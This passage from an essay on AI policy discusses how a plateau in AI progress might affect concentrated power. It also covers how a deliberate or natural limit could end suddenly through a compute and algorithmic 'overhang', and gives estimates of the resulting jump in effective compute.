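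The effect on concentrated power is harder to predict. Competition would weaken the leading AI companies if others could match their models, but cheap AI would still strengthen any government or large employer that wanted to replace people who might refuse an order. They would still depend on soldiers, drivers, technicians and others whose physical work AI could not do. The weak links that hold back economic growth would therefore also limit how far a small group could govern without everyone else's cooperation, although capable robots would remove much of that protection.

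### How a plateau could end suddenly

A deliberate limit on AI could fail in a day, and the resulting jump in capabilities might be large. While the limit was in force, researchers would keep finding better methods and companies would keep buying chips. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, companies no longer held back could catch up quickly. Thieves could also pass the new methods to a rival that had never agreed to the limit.

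If a limit lasts two years while, as in the earlier figures, better methods triple efficiency each year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, a company could then train a model with about 56 times as much effective compute as before. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Ord estimates about 70-fold for each step. The jump after the limit would be somewhat smaller than either estimate, but it could come from one training run lasting a few months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic sees the same danger in a limit on pretraining, because companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

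Larsen and colleagues don't think this makes limits pointless. An overhang does harm overall only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good, and governments could lift a limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, so that less unused progress built up. That would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, since a good idea can come from a small experiment or from someone working on paper.

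A natural plateau could end just as abruptly. OpenAI's pretraining stall ended that way in early 2026, and outsiders did not see the figures until November. In the frozen world, the danger would grow with time. If someone discovered in 2036 how to make models learn continuously from experience, the world would already have a vast stock of cheap chips, and AI agents would already have access to most companies' computers. A developer could release the method as a software update, and agents that people had trusted for ten years because they never changed would begin to learn.
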